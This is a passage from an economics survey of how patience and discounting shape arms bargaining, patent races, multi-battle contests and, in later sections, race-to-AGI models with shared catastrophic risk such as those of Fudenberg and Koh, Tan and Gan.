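Garfinkel and Skaperdas accept that the treaty would work but deny that rivals without a higher authority could enforce it. Skaperdas gives the example of warlords, who can agree on how to divide revenue today because each has warriors who will fight if the other takes more than its share. They cannot enforce a contract to dismiss their warriors, because they would need those warriors to enforce it. Rivals can therefore make short-term bargains under the threat of war, but not a lasting agreement to disarm.

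This reply is convincing if a treaty requires complete disarmament, but a treaty could instead leave each side with enough arms to deter an attack. In the second period of the guns-and-butter model, with resources of 100 each and φ = 0.8, bargaining leads each side to build 44 guns. If each held only about 14, neither would gain by secretly building more and attacking. Each side builds the other 30 or so only to win a better share in the bargaining, and because both do so, neither gets a better share.

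If the rivals could agree to keep second-period arms at the lowest level that deters a surprise attack, the critical φ at γ = 1 would rise from 0.78 to about 0.88. That would prevent many of the wars in the model, but not the least destructive ones, which take more arms to deter. The agreement would also need a rule that extra guns do not earn a larger share, because otherwise each side would have a reason to exceed the limit even if it did not intend to attack.

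Retaliation might enforce such limits without a court, as in the textbook argument for patience, but rivals in a two-period model have almost no opportunity to retaliate. Skaperdas answers this objection more directly with a version that has no last period, in which greater patience again leads to war. He considers only Markov-perfect equilibria, which exclude punishment for past violations. He argues that retaliatory strategies require trust that hostile rivals would struggle to maintain.

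Trust is only part of the problem, because a victim must also survive to retaliate. In the guns-and-butter model, each side chooses its guns without seeing the other's choice, and a war can follow in the same period. If both sides had disarmed, one that secretly built a few guns could eliminate the other before it could respond. Even if the rivals distrusted each other, this would change if inspections revealed new arms in time for a response, or if each side had forces that could survive a first attack.

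The objection is much stronger where courts or other institutions can enforce agreements, but such institutions may take a long time to develop. Skaperdas gives the example of Bologna, where families built about 200 towers during the clan warfare of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Relative calm alternated with open fighting, and informal understandings lasted until some change upset them. Patient families might have gained a great deal from a lasting agreement to disarm, but their patience gave them no way to enforce one.

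## The view from research races, where the prize matters more than the wait

In a research race, rivals compete to be first with the same discovery. They don't attack each other, and the loser usually survives, so a patient firm cannot save on arms by eliminating its rival. Patience can still affect how hard the rivals work, because patient firms mind a long wait less and put a higher value on a prize that pays out for many years. In economists' models of patent races, the wait usually has little effect on spending, but the value of the prize has a large one.

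### Buying a chance of success

In the standard model, a firm's research spending determines its hazard, the rate at which success occurs given that it has not yet occurred. A firm with a hazard of 25% a year has about a 2% chance of succeeding in any month, however long it has been trying, and can expect to wait four years. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, used this model for firms that choose their research spending once, at the start. Dasgupta and Stiglitz published a similar model in 1980.

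Suppose two rivals have hazards x and y, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize, worth V on the day of the discovery. The first rival wins with probability x/(x+y), which is the ratio rule again. The average wait is 1/(x+y), and discounting at rate r over this uncertain wait multiplies the value of the prize by (x+y)/(r+x+y). If each unit of spending buys one unit of hazard, the first rival's expected payoff is

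xV/(r+x+y) − x.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 million and each million spent adds one percentage point of hazard a year. At a discount rate of zero, the race is equivalent to the one-shot contest, and each of the two rivals spends $25 million. Their combined hazard is then 50% a year, so the average wait is two years. Each spends $24.3 million at a discount rate of 10% and still spends $15.5 million at 50%. They spend nothing only when the rate reaches 100%, because the first million spent would then return at most $1 million.

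Discounting has so little effect at first because r appears in the formula only as an addition to y, so a higher discount rate affects the first rival in the same way as a little more effort from the second. When both spend 25, each is at the peak of its best-reply curve, where a small change in the other's effort hardly changes its own best effort. Discounting makes a distant prize less valuable but also gives the rivals a reason to hurry, and at low rates the two effects nearly cancel.

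Discounting matters more when research is slow, because its effect depends on the size of the discount rate relative to the combined hazard. If each million bought only a tenth of a percentage point of hazard, the average wait without discounting would be twenty years. Each rival would then spend 24.3 million at a discount rate of 1%, 15.5 million at 5% and nothing at 10%.

The wait also matters more when spending cannot shorten it, for example if the winner needs another ten years to bring its discovery to market.

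### Paying up front and paying as one goes

Loury's firms pay the full cost at the start, even if a rival succeeds the next day. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, reformulated his model so that each firm pays a running cost until somebody succeeds. If a hazard of x costs c(x) a year, the first rival's expected payoff becomes

Q = (xV − c(x))/(r+x+y).

*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) compares the two versions. In Lee and Wilde's, leaving aside any fixed cost of entry, a firm should raise its hazard rate x until the marginal cost, c′(x), equals V − Q. V is the value of winning, and Q is the value of still being in the race, which the firm gives up when it wins. A higher discount rate lowers Q, so for a prize of given value, less patient firms work slightly faster.

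The table compares the two ways of paying for a prize fixed at 100 million. In the second row, a hazard of x costs 50x² million a year, so a hazard of 100% a year would cost 50 million a year.

| Spending by each rival, in millions | r = 0 | r = 10% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid up front, in total | 25.0 | 24.3 | 15.5 |
| Paid as one goes, per year | 22.2 | 24.2 | 29.5 |

When more firms enter, each firm spends less in Loury's model but spends at a higher rate in Lee and Wilde's. In both models, a firm's payoff depends on the sum of the discount rate and its rivals' hazard rates, so the firm responds to a higher discount rate as it would to more competition.

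*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) argues that running costs are more realistic than upfront costs, since firms can stop spending when a rival wins a secure patent. A laboratory built for one project is closer to Loury's case of upfront costs, because its owner cannot recover the money. Vickers sketches a model with both kinds of cost, in which a firm pays for equipment at the start and for researchers until the race ends. He does not reach a definite result, even for the effect of adding rivals.

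Reinganum's own model lets firms change their research effort over time, and she finds that a higher discount rate may raise effort at some dates and lower it at others. This result depends on an unusual assumption, that the prize has the same present value whenever a firm wins it. Waiting then doesn't reduce the prize's present value, while discounting reduces the present value of later research costs, so firms work harder as time passes. With two rivals and no final date, effort grows at the discount rate, so at 10% it doubles about every seven years. Vickers shows that if firms discount the prize in the same way as the costs and face no final date, their effort is constant and matches that in the Lee and Wilde model.

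### How long the prize lasts

So far V has been fixed, as if the winner received a single payment. If the prize instead pays v a year and the winner loses it at rate μ, V is v/(r+μ), as for the eroding lead in the basic contest. In Loury's model the winner receives the income forever, so μ = 0. Patience now affects spending through V as well as through the wait, and the effect through V is much larger when the prize lasts.

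Two prizes are each worth 100 million at a discount rate of 10%. One pays 10 million a year forever. The other pays 50 million a year at first, but the winner loses it at a rate of 40% a year. The table shows what each rival spends up front if, as before, each million adds one percentage point of hazard.

| Spending by each rival, in millions | r = 20% | r = 10% | r = 5% | r = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
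| 10 a year forever | 9.1 | 24.3 | 49.9 | 125.0 |
| 50 a year, lost at 40% a year | 18.2 | 24.3 | 27.6 | 29.7 |

Halving the discount rate from 10% to 5% doubles spending on the lasting prize and raises spending on the short-lived one by about 14%. If V had stayed at 100 million, the same change would have raised spending only from 24.3 million to 24.8 million. Almost all of the increase for the lasting prize therefore comes from its higher value.

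With running costs, patience speeds up the race overall, because it raises the value of a lasting prize and this outweighs its slight slowing effect. When r falls from 10% to 5%, each firm's hazard rises from 70% to 135% a year, and its annual spending rises from 24 million to 91 million. Patience can slow such a race if the prize is very short-lived. With these costs and a discount rate near zero, that happens only if the winner expects to keep the prize for less than two thirds of the time the race takes.

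A reward for losers weakens the incentive to race. Reinganum finds that a larger payoff to the winner speeds up research, while a larger payoff to an imitator slows it until the final date. As in the contest for a lasting prize, the incentive depends on the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing. If imitators soon share the market, greater patience raises the value of coming second as well as first, so the gap may grow very little.

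These results assume that speed endangers nobody, so they do not cover races in which haste could cause a disaster for everyone. They also assume that the firms can finance any research they find worthwhile. Greater patience may make a discovery more valuable to a firm short of cash without enabling it to spend more.

### When rivals can see who is ahead

Vickers objects that these models do not really describe races, because past effort gives a firm no advantage. A firm that has worked for ten years without success has the same chance of succeeding tomorrow as one that started today and spends at the same rate. In many real projects, researchers complete one stage after another and can see whether they are ahead.

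Preemption occurs when a leader's position makes its rival give up. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers studied rivals who take turns to advance toward a finishing line with no uncertainty. A follower gives up if it knows that the leader can outdo any effort it could reasonably make, because continuing would only add to its costs. They found that one side can usually proceed as though its rival did not exist, and that any effect the rival has on that side's behaviour occurs only at the outset. Fudenberg and colleagues developed a related model in 1983.

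Vickers notes that how far ahead a leader must be depends on the distance to the finish, and also on how much each side values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it does research. Suppose each step of a project costs 10 and takes one period, and completing the last step brings a prize of 100. A firm with no rival would start with at most five steps to go if δ = 0.8, and at most seven if δ = 0.9. So a patient firm seven steps from the finish can beat an impatient one six steps away, because the impatient firm would not finish even without a rival.

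If both firms become more patient, they will enter longer races, but a small lead can still decide the outcome. They may then compete hardest at the start, when each still has a chance to get ahead.

Uncertainty makes preemption less abrupt. In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023), contestants choose between steady progress and a gamble. Only the current leader can succeed at any moment, and each contestant pays a running cost until it drops out or the contest ends. A follower close behind gambles even if the gamble's average return is poor, because steady progress would leave it behind. It quits once the gap becomes too large. Without an effective gamble, preemption is abrupt again, and even a slight disadvantage makes the follower drop out at once.

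Patience makes the follower in Liu's model more persistent, but often only slightly. If the gamble has the same average return as steady progress, the gap at which the follower quits is proportional to 1/√(r+λ), where r is the discount rate and λ is the leader's hazard of success. With λ at 50% a year and a fixed prize, halving r from 10% to 5% widens that gap by about 4%. Patience has a bigger effect if the prize is a lasting income, because a lower discount rate then makes the prize worth more, and a larger prize also keeps the follower in the contest longer.

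A leader may work harder than its follower even when neither drops out. In the model in *A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen 1989, unpublished draft), both sides try hardest when they are level, and the leader outspends the follower in every period except the last. Catching up is less attractive to the follower because it leads to an expensive fight between equals. The leader defends its lead both to avoid that expense and to keep its higher income.

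### Contests made of many battles

Some contests consist of separate battles, such as presidential primaries in different states or patent lawsuits in several countries. An early win can produce a discouragement effect, in which the trailing side spends less because it has little chance of catching up. The leader can then spend less too.

Suppose, for example, that two sides compete in a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, with the ratio rule deciding each battle and one period passing between battles. If the score reaches 1–1, each side spends 25 on the deciding battle and expects a net payoff of 25. At 1–0, the trailing side's stake is therefore only 25δ, the discounted value of reaching that battle. The leader gets 100 if it wins and a position worth 25δ if it loses, so its stake is 100 − 25δ.

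| Prize of 100, best of three | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's spending in the first battle | 9.9 | 15.3 | 16.4 |
| Leader's spending in the second battle | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.1 |
| Trailing side's spending in the second battle | 1.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Trailing side's chance of winning the second battle | 12.5% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Expected total spending | 37 | 59 | 64 |

Patience reduces the trailing side's discouragement because that side needs two more wins, while the leader needs only one. A side that discounts heavily has little reason to spend on a battle now if the prize is still at least one more battle away. Patience also raises spending in the first battle, since neither side can win the prize until the second.

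Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that, even without discounting, total expected effort stays below the value of the prize in every contest that can end after a finite number of battles. The result holds for a broad class of rules for deciding each battle. Under the ratio rule, total expected effort is less than 1 − (1/4)^L of the prize, where L is the number of battles in the shortest possible contest. For a best-of-three contest, L is 2 and the limit is about 94%, well above the actual 64%.

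The limit approaches 100% as L rises, but Deng and colleagues show that best-of-many contests do not use up the whole prize, however long they are. Neither does a tug-of-war, in which a side wins by getting a certain number of battles ahead. As one side's lead grows, it becomes almost certain to win, and the other side effectively gives up long before the contest is over.

They trace this result to exchangeability. A contest is exchangeable if the order of past wins makes no difference. In a best-of-five contest, for example, a side with two wins and one loss is in the same position whichever battle it lost. An early win therefore keeps its full value, and a leader can build on it.

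Requiring a side to win several battles in a row removes this property, because one loss erases the leader's run and puts its rival one win ahead. As the required run grows longer, a lead of any given size becomes less decisive, and total effort approaches the value of the prize. The table gives expected effort under the ratio rule, without discounting.

| Total effort as a share of the prize | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
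|---|---|---|---|
| First to win n battles | 50% | 64% | 64% |
| First to lead by n battles | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| First to win n battles in a row | 50% | 68% | 78% |

Deng and colleagues also give a general condition for effort to use up almost the whole prize. Each side must be very likely to reach a position, before the end, where it expects to gain almost nothing, so whoever dominates is likely to lose that dominance before winning the prize. A tug-of-war can meet this condition if chance sometimes returns it to the starting position. So can a contest in which changes in the environment upset an incumbent's lead, as a new technology might.

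Rivals therefore have more reason to keep spending if they can easily overturn a lead during the contest, but less reason to compete for the prize if the winner will soon lose it. A fast-moving technology may create both conditions, so the speed of change alone is not enough to predict whether rivals will spend more.

### Last stands

A trailing player may fight harder if losing brings a penalty. Gelder (2014), in *From Custer to Thermopylae*, adds a losing penalty and discounting to a two-player race. The trailing player makes a last stand to avoid the penalty, rather than giving up as in earlier models, and the leader defends its lead if the trailing player threatens it.

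In a best-of-three contest without discounting, a penalty for losing acts like a larger prize. It raises both sides' stakes in the same proportion and leaves the trailing side with a 25% chance of winning the second battle. With discounting, the trailing side also gains from winning that battle because it postpones the penalty. If the penalty equals the prize, the trailing side's chance rises to 27.5% at δ = 0.9 and 37.5% at δ = 0.5. If the penalty is four times the prize and δ is 0.5, the trailing side spends more than the leader and has a 52.5% chance.

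A large enough penalty for losing reverses the effect of patience on the trailing side's chances. When the penalty is less than a third of the prize, a tied contest still has a positive value, and patience improves the trailing side's chance of reaching a tie. When the penalty is larger, even a tied contest has a negative value, and the trailing side fights partly to delay a likely defeat. A more patient side gains less from that delay. Among contestants facing severe penalties, those who discount heavily therefore fight hardest when behind. An example is a government that expects to fall if it loses a war.

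*Dynamic behavior and player types in majoritarian multi-battle contests* (Gelder and Kovenock, 2017) reports a laboratory test of last stands and surrender. Support was mixed in the combined data but clearer in the behaviour of individual players.

### Leaders who put off the work

Contestants can also be present-biased, meaning that they give extra weight to the present over all later periods, which a single discount factor does not capture. Suppose a contestant halves the value of all future payoffs but otherwise does not discount them. It will not invest 30 today for a reward of 50 next period, because it values that reward at 25. It would plan to invest 30 next period for a reward of 50 the period after, because it halves both amounts. But when next period comes, it faces the original choice again and puts off the investment.

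An ordinary discounter who halves the value of next period's payoff would value a payoff ten periods away at about a thousandth of its full amount. The present-biased contestant still values it at half, so it may value a lasting prize highly and yet delay the work needed to win it.

In *Chasing Contests*, Chen and Liu (2025) study a present-biased leader and a chaser without this bias. A contestant needs two breakthroughs before a fixed deadline to win, and the leader starts with one. Neither discounts the future in the ordinary way. The leader waits before starting work, while the chaser starts at once but gives up if it has not made its first breakthrough by a certain time.

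If the organiser of the contest announces the chaser's first breakthrough, the leader starts earlier than it would without that news. This pressure has less effect on a more present-biased leader. A leader that cared more about the future would therefore race harder by starting sooner, even though the prize is a fixed sum that is worth no more to a patient winner. If the organiser keeps the chaser's progress secret, the leader chooses a starting time between the two it would choose if it knew whether the chaser had succeeded. Secrecy never makes the chaser give up sooner, because its first breakthrough no longer alerts the leader.

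## The view that a shared danger turns patience into restraint

In models of patent races, speed endangers nobody. Economists who study the race to build advanced AI often assume instead that haste can cause a disaster that ruins both the leader and the follower, for example if a developer loses control of its system. Rivals who care about the future then have more to lose, and in some of these models they slow down.

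Fudenberg and Koh make the fullest case for this view in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). They ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g, which is between zero and one. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster may strike at any time, and the hazard may grow as the leader gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because a firm above the threshold remains dangerous until the threshold catches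 up.

At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. If both firms race, both profits grow at α−β. If both firms pace, Fudenberg and Koh's term for advancing only as fast as safety does, both profits grow at g(α−β). Development costs nothing. The discount rate r is higher than α−β, so the value of endless growth is finite.

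Suppose first that the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. For two firms that start level at the threshold, pacing forever is worth

1/(r − g(α−β))

per unit of current profit, and racing forever is worth

1/(r + λ − (α−β)).

Pacing is at least as good when

λ ≥ (1−g)(α−β).

At every date, racing adds (1−g)(α−β) to the growth of profits and λ to the risk of losing them, so the comparison between the two does not depend on how heavily the firms discount.

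For example, suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 6%, while safety advances at half that speed. Pacing is then better if the hazard is at least 2% a year. At a hazard of 3% and a discount rate of 10%, pacing is worth 12.5 times current annual profit and racing is worth 11.1 times. At a discount rate of 5%, the figures are 33 and 25. Greater patience increases the gain from pacing, but it doesn't make pacing better than racing when the hazard is below 2%.

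### Racing, pacing or either

Two firms that would both gain from pacing may still race. If a leader slows to the speed of safety while its rival races regardless, the leader avoids the danger for as long as it stays in front. But it gives up profit growth of (1−g)α, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. Slowing pays only if λ is above (1−g)α, which is 5% a year in the example.

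The two cutoffs create three regions. Below 2%, racing is an equilibrium. Firms that start level at the threshold do not pace forever in any Markov-perfect equilibrium, because either firm could do better by racing, however the other responded. Between 2% and 5%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 5%, pacing is still an equilibrium but perpetual racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.

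In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh simulate a firm that is slightly ahead and slows until its rival draws level. If the rival then slows too, the danger never returns. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. Its payoff is then 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. This difference of less than 2% is enough to keep both firms racing.

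Threats of retaliation do not enlarge the pacing region. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat of racing forever can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is better than racing for both firms, which is the condition already derived. Each firm sees the other speed up and can respond at once, so cheating does not bring the one-period windfall that patience has to outweigh in the textbook argument.

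### Where patience comes in

Patience does change the regions if the danger grows as the firms move further beyond the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarize a rising hazard with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. It is an average of the hazards the firms would face during a race, with less weight on later dates. A lower discount rate shifts weight toward the later dates, when the hazard is higher, so the effective hazard rises, which favors pacing.

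The table uses the same example, except that the hazard starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point for every year the firms race. The cutoffs are still 2% and 5%.

| Discount rate | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective hazard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Equilibrium | racing only | either | either | pacing only |

In this example, patience alone moves the firms from one end of the range to the other. Faster safety progress also favors pacing. But if the hazard rises steadily from zero, and slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

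Patience also affects how long level firms will wait if they have already passed the threshold. During a pause, their profits stop growing and the danger continues, but they can grow safely afterward. With a constant hazard of 3%, firms that discount at 10% will wait up to 2.6 years for safety to catch up, and firms that discount at 5% will wait up to 6.4 years. If safety is further behind than that, they keep racing. So r affects whether firms that have overshot will return to pacing from the threshold, even where it doesn't affect whether such pacing is an equilibrium.

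Patience matters in a third way when firms can race in secret. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them, and they bring neither profit nor danger until then. A firm can therefore build a lead before its rival reacts. The lead raises that firm's profit by a fixed proportion, but the chance that a disaster has already happened keeps growing once both firms are racing. A patient firm gives more weight to this growing risk.

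With a constant hazard of 3%, pacing remains possible with a lag of up to about 5 years at a discount rate of 10%, and about 12 years at 5%. These limits are long because 3% is well above the lower cutoff. At a hazard of 2.2%, they fall to about 10 months and 2.2 years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track progress inside the firms could make pacing easier by shortening the lag.

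*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows the same pattern in a related model where stopping is final. Only development is dangerous in this model, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep profiting from what they have built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the discount rate r does not affect the limits on how far they will go. These limits depend on whether the next advance raises profit faster than it adds danger, and r scales both sides of that comparison equally.

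The discount rate returns when news of a stop arrives late. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and only afterward enjoys a safer future. If news arrives at rate ω and both the hazard and the growth rates are constant, racing forever is an equilibrium when ω is below

rα/(λ − α + β).

With the same α and β as before and a hazard of 12% a year, firms that discount at 10% may race forever if news takes more than 8 years on average to arrive. For firms that discount at 5%, the threshold is 16 years.

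A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that the rival is a "crazy type" who races regardless. With the same numbers and almost instant news, racing forever remains an equilibrium if each firm thinks there is less than a 31% chance that its rival is rational. At a discount rate of 5%, that threshold drops to 21%, so more patient firms need less trust that their rival is rational.

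*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* shows an exception to this pattern. When r + λ is less than α, two firms can do better than pacing by taking turns to develop beyond the safety threshold. At the first example's constant hazard of 3%, this applies to firms that discount at less than 7%. A firm's profit during its own turn grows faster than discounting and danger together reduce it, so patient firms may accept some risk of disaster in exchange for later growth. This result relies on profits growing exponentially with capability and might disappear if they leveled off.

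### Why patience has the opposite effect here

Patient players give more weight to lasting outcomes. This favors attack in the models where war eliminates the loser, because victory is permanent and most of the losses from fighting come immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, patience favors restraint because racing can win a firm a lead but never removes its rival, while a disaster would end the firm's profits for good.

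A simpler choice, made only once, separates the two effects. Suppose that two rivals each earn 1 a year forever if both hold back. If one accelerates alone, it risks a disaster with probability p that would end its income. If there is no disaster, it earns an extra 0.5 a year until its lead erodes, which happens at rate μ. Holding back is at least as good if

p/(1−p) ≥ 0.5r/(r+μ).

If the lead is permanent (μ = 0), the rival holds back when p is at least one third, whatever its discount rate. If the lead erodes at 20% a year, a risk of 14% is enough to deter a rival that discounts at 10%, and a risk of 9% is enough to deter one that discounts at 5%. Patience therefore restrains rivals to the extent that a disaster would outlast a lead. If the lead were permanent and the damage temporary, patience would encourage acceleration instead.

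A model with a single decision has no dates, so discounting can affect it only if it is already included in the value of the prize or the harm from the disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built an early model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, AI developers decide once how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the value of arriving first weakens their incentive to be careful. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) add market structure to a one-time choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed.

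Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply the same approach to the choice to accelerate in a model for the research organization RAND. When the advantage of moving first is large, each side accelerates whatever the other does. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium when the expected harm from a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) exceeds that advantage. Patience helps in such a game only if it increases the discounted harm from a disaster by more than it increases the discounted value of being first.

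### A danger that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared disaster does not deter rivals at all. In Tan's model, two players can each deploy an AGI at cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the first to deploy it wins a prize worth V. Otherwise both players lose D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, leading is worth

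πV − (1−π)D − I,

and following is worth

−(1−π)D.

The expected cost of disaster is in both expressions, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. Suppose deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 80% and a disaster costs each player 100. Each player will try to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, even though deploying brings an expected loss if the prize is worth less than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the disaster costs 200, the upper end rises to 62.5 and the lower end stays at 12.5.

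Tan adds that this cancellation holds whatever the players' discount rates. The threshold of 12.5 does not depend on the discount rate, but V may. If winning brings an income of 1 a year forever, the prize is worth 10 at a discount rate of 10% and 20 at 5%. Impatient players would not rush to deploy, while patient ones would, at an expected loss of 14. Patience makes the race worse here because it raises the value of a permanent victory and the harm from a disaster does not affect who moves first.

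The cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares leading with following at the same moment, so if a player holds back, its rival deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with a rival who never slows cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone. But in their pacing equilibrium, the rival slows too. Waiting together would also help in Tan's model, because the chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on safety research. The threshold leaves out this benefit because it does not cover the case in which both players wait.

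Tan then allows each player to believe that its own system would be safer than its rival's. The danger no longer cancels out, and it adds D times the perceived difference in safety to the gain from deploying first. With the numbers above, a player who thinks its own chance of success is 80% and its rival's is 70% sees an additional gain of 10, which covers the cost of deployment. If the disaster would destroy a lasting stream of benefits, a more patient player puts a higher value on D and so has a stronger reason to go first. Patience can therefore speed up a race when each player thinks its own system is safer.

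### What a month of delay must buy

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies how much discounting matters compared with the other reasons to race. The model follows AI labs from the point where their systems can automate machine-learning engineering until those systems surpass human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to use for making its systems more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Slower development delays arrival but gives safety research more time, and a disaster at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

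Suppose that three labs are racing and one considers taking a month longer. In Gan's main scenario, the delay lowers its expected payoff by 0.25% through discounting and another 2.5% through worse odds of winning. The lab's own systems account for only a third of the total danger, and it accepts the delay only if that third of the danger falls by at least 2.75 percentage points. This means that the same delay by all three labs would have to cut the total danger by about 8.3 points.

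With N labs, Gan's general expression for this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N−1)π,

where κ measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds and π now stands for the prize's share of the industry's total value. Labs that all followed a common rule would accept a month's delay whenever it cut the hazard by r, or 0.25 points, because moving together leaves their odds of winning unchanged. The racing hurdle is higher for two reasons. Each lab ignores the harm that its own speed does to the other labs' prospects, which Gan calls the hazard externality. It adds (N−1)r, or 0.5 points. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5 points.

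Halving the discount rate halves the hurdle under a common rule but lowers the racing hurdle only from about 8.3 to 7.9 points. Patience therefore greatly affects the pace labs would choose together but has very little effect on the pace they choose separately. In Gan's scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of disaster, while a common rule would stretch development to 69 months and reduce that chance to 6%.

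The small effect of patience on racing depends on the prize being fixed. Gan holds both the prize and the value each lab keeps if it loses constant across discount rates. The table shows what happens to the racing hurdle if a lower discount rate also changes these values.

| Racing hurdle, in points a month | Discounting | Hazard externality | Contest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main scenario | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
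| r halved, values fixed | 0.13 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| r halved, prize doubles | 0.13 | 0.25 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| r halved, value kept by losers doubles | 0.13 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Patience makes the labs race harder if the prize is a permanent income and the losers' business is short-lived, but it slows them considerably if the prize is short-lived and every surviving lab keeps a lasting business. If both values double, the prize's share of the total is unchanged and the hurdle is again 7.9 points.

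Discounting also matters more when the danger is smaller. If racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of disaster instead of 75%, the racing hurdle is only about 1.7 points, of which discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75. Halving the discount rate then lowers the hurdle by about a fifth.

None of these figures is estimated from data. Gan assumes the discount rate and takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest, κ, so that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, which is also an assumption. The 7.5 points are therefore what discounting and the hazard externality leave unexplained. If the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12%, those two forces alone push labs past the assumed half, and no value of κ fits.

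The share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest also depends on the order in which the contest and the hazard externality are removed. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in disaster risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if it is removed second, because the two forces amplify each other.

The hurdle rises with the number of labs, from 5.0 points with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find an effect in the same direction, although each new lab in Gan's model adds its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. Restraint by one lab achieves little. If one of three labs adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%.

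Patience would have its full effect again if every lab published its capabilities findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, because its research would advance the others' systems too. The hurdle would fall to r, as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave out some findings, which would restore part of the incentive to race.

### Whether a patient developer would wait

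Even without a rival, patience does not always favor delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when developing AI far more capable than humans would be best for people alive today. If development is delayed, some of them will die before the technology arrives, a loss that firms in the other models do not face.

Suppose that people face a 2% chance of dying each year, that a successful launch would end this risk, and that a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. If longer life is the only benefit, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of disaster by at least 0.6 percentage points for people who discount at 5%, and by at least 1.4 points for people who discount at 1%. The patient group is more willing to launch because it puts more value on the added years, most of which are far away. If a successful launch would also make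 each year of life twice as good, the required cut becomes 3.1 points for the impatient group and 1.9 points for the patient group. The patient group is then more willing to wait, because impatient people are in more of a hurry to enjoy the improvement.

Danger may also make people less patient. Tan reports that Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a higher existential risk makes people discount the future more and invest less in reducing the risk. A constant danger that rivals cannot influence has the same effect as a higher discount rate. In the example of two firms waiting for safety to catch up, an unavoidable 5% yearly risk from another source would cut the longest wait from 6.4 years to 2.6.

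## What two-period models leave out

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, racing never removes a rival. In the guns-and-butter model, where patience leads to war, a single battle removes the loser for good, and only one more period follows. Having only one later period makes war look less attractive than it would be in a long rivalry, because victory saves only one round of arming. Assuming that the loser is gone for good has the opposite effect, because many real losers survive and recover.

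### Each extra period brings another arms bill

In the two-period model, the rivals fight when φ(1+γ) > 1 + γ/(1+φ), where φ is the share of output that survives a war and γ is the weight of the second period. As γ grows without limit, this condition becomes φ > 1/(1+φ), which holds only if φ is above about 0.618. Rivals in the model therefore won't fight a war that destroys more than about 38% of output. This limit exists because rivals who settle keep 1/(1+φ) of their second-period resources after paying for guns. At φ = 0.5, settling leaves them two thirds of those resources, while a war would leave half.

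Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest that adding more periods amounts to choosing a larger γ. Working out a third period shows that it does more than that. Suppose each period's resources are γ times the previous period's output, and γ is so large that only the last period matters. Rivals who settle in the first period must now arm twice more. In the middle period they are bargaining over everything that follows, so they arm heavily and keep only 1/(1+φ+φ²) of their resources as butter. In the last period they keep 1/(1+φ) of what grows from that. Fighting at the start is better if

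φ > 1/[(1+φ)(1+φ+φ²)],

which holds when φ is above about 0.43. No value of γ gives so low a threshold in the two-period model.

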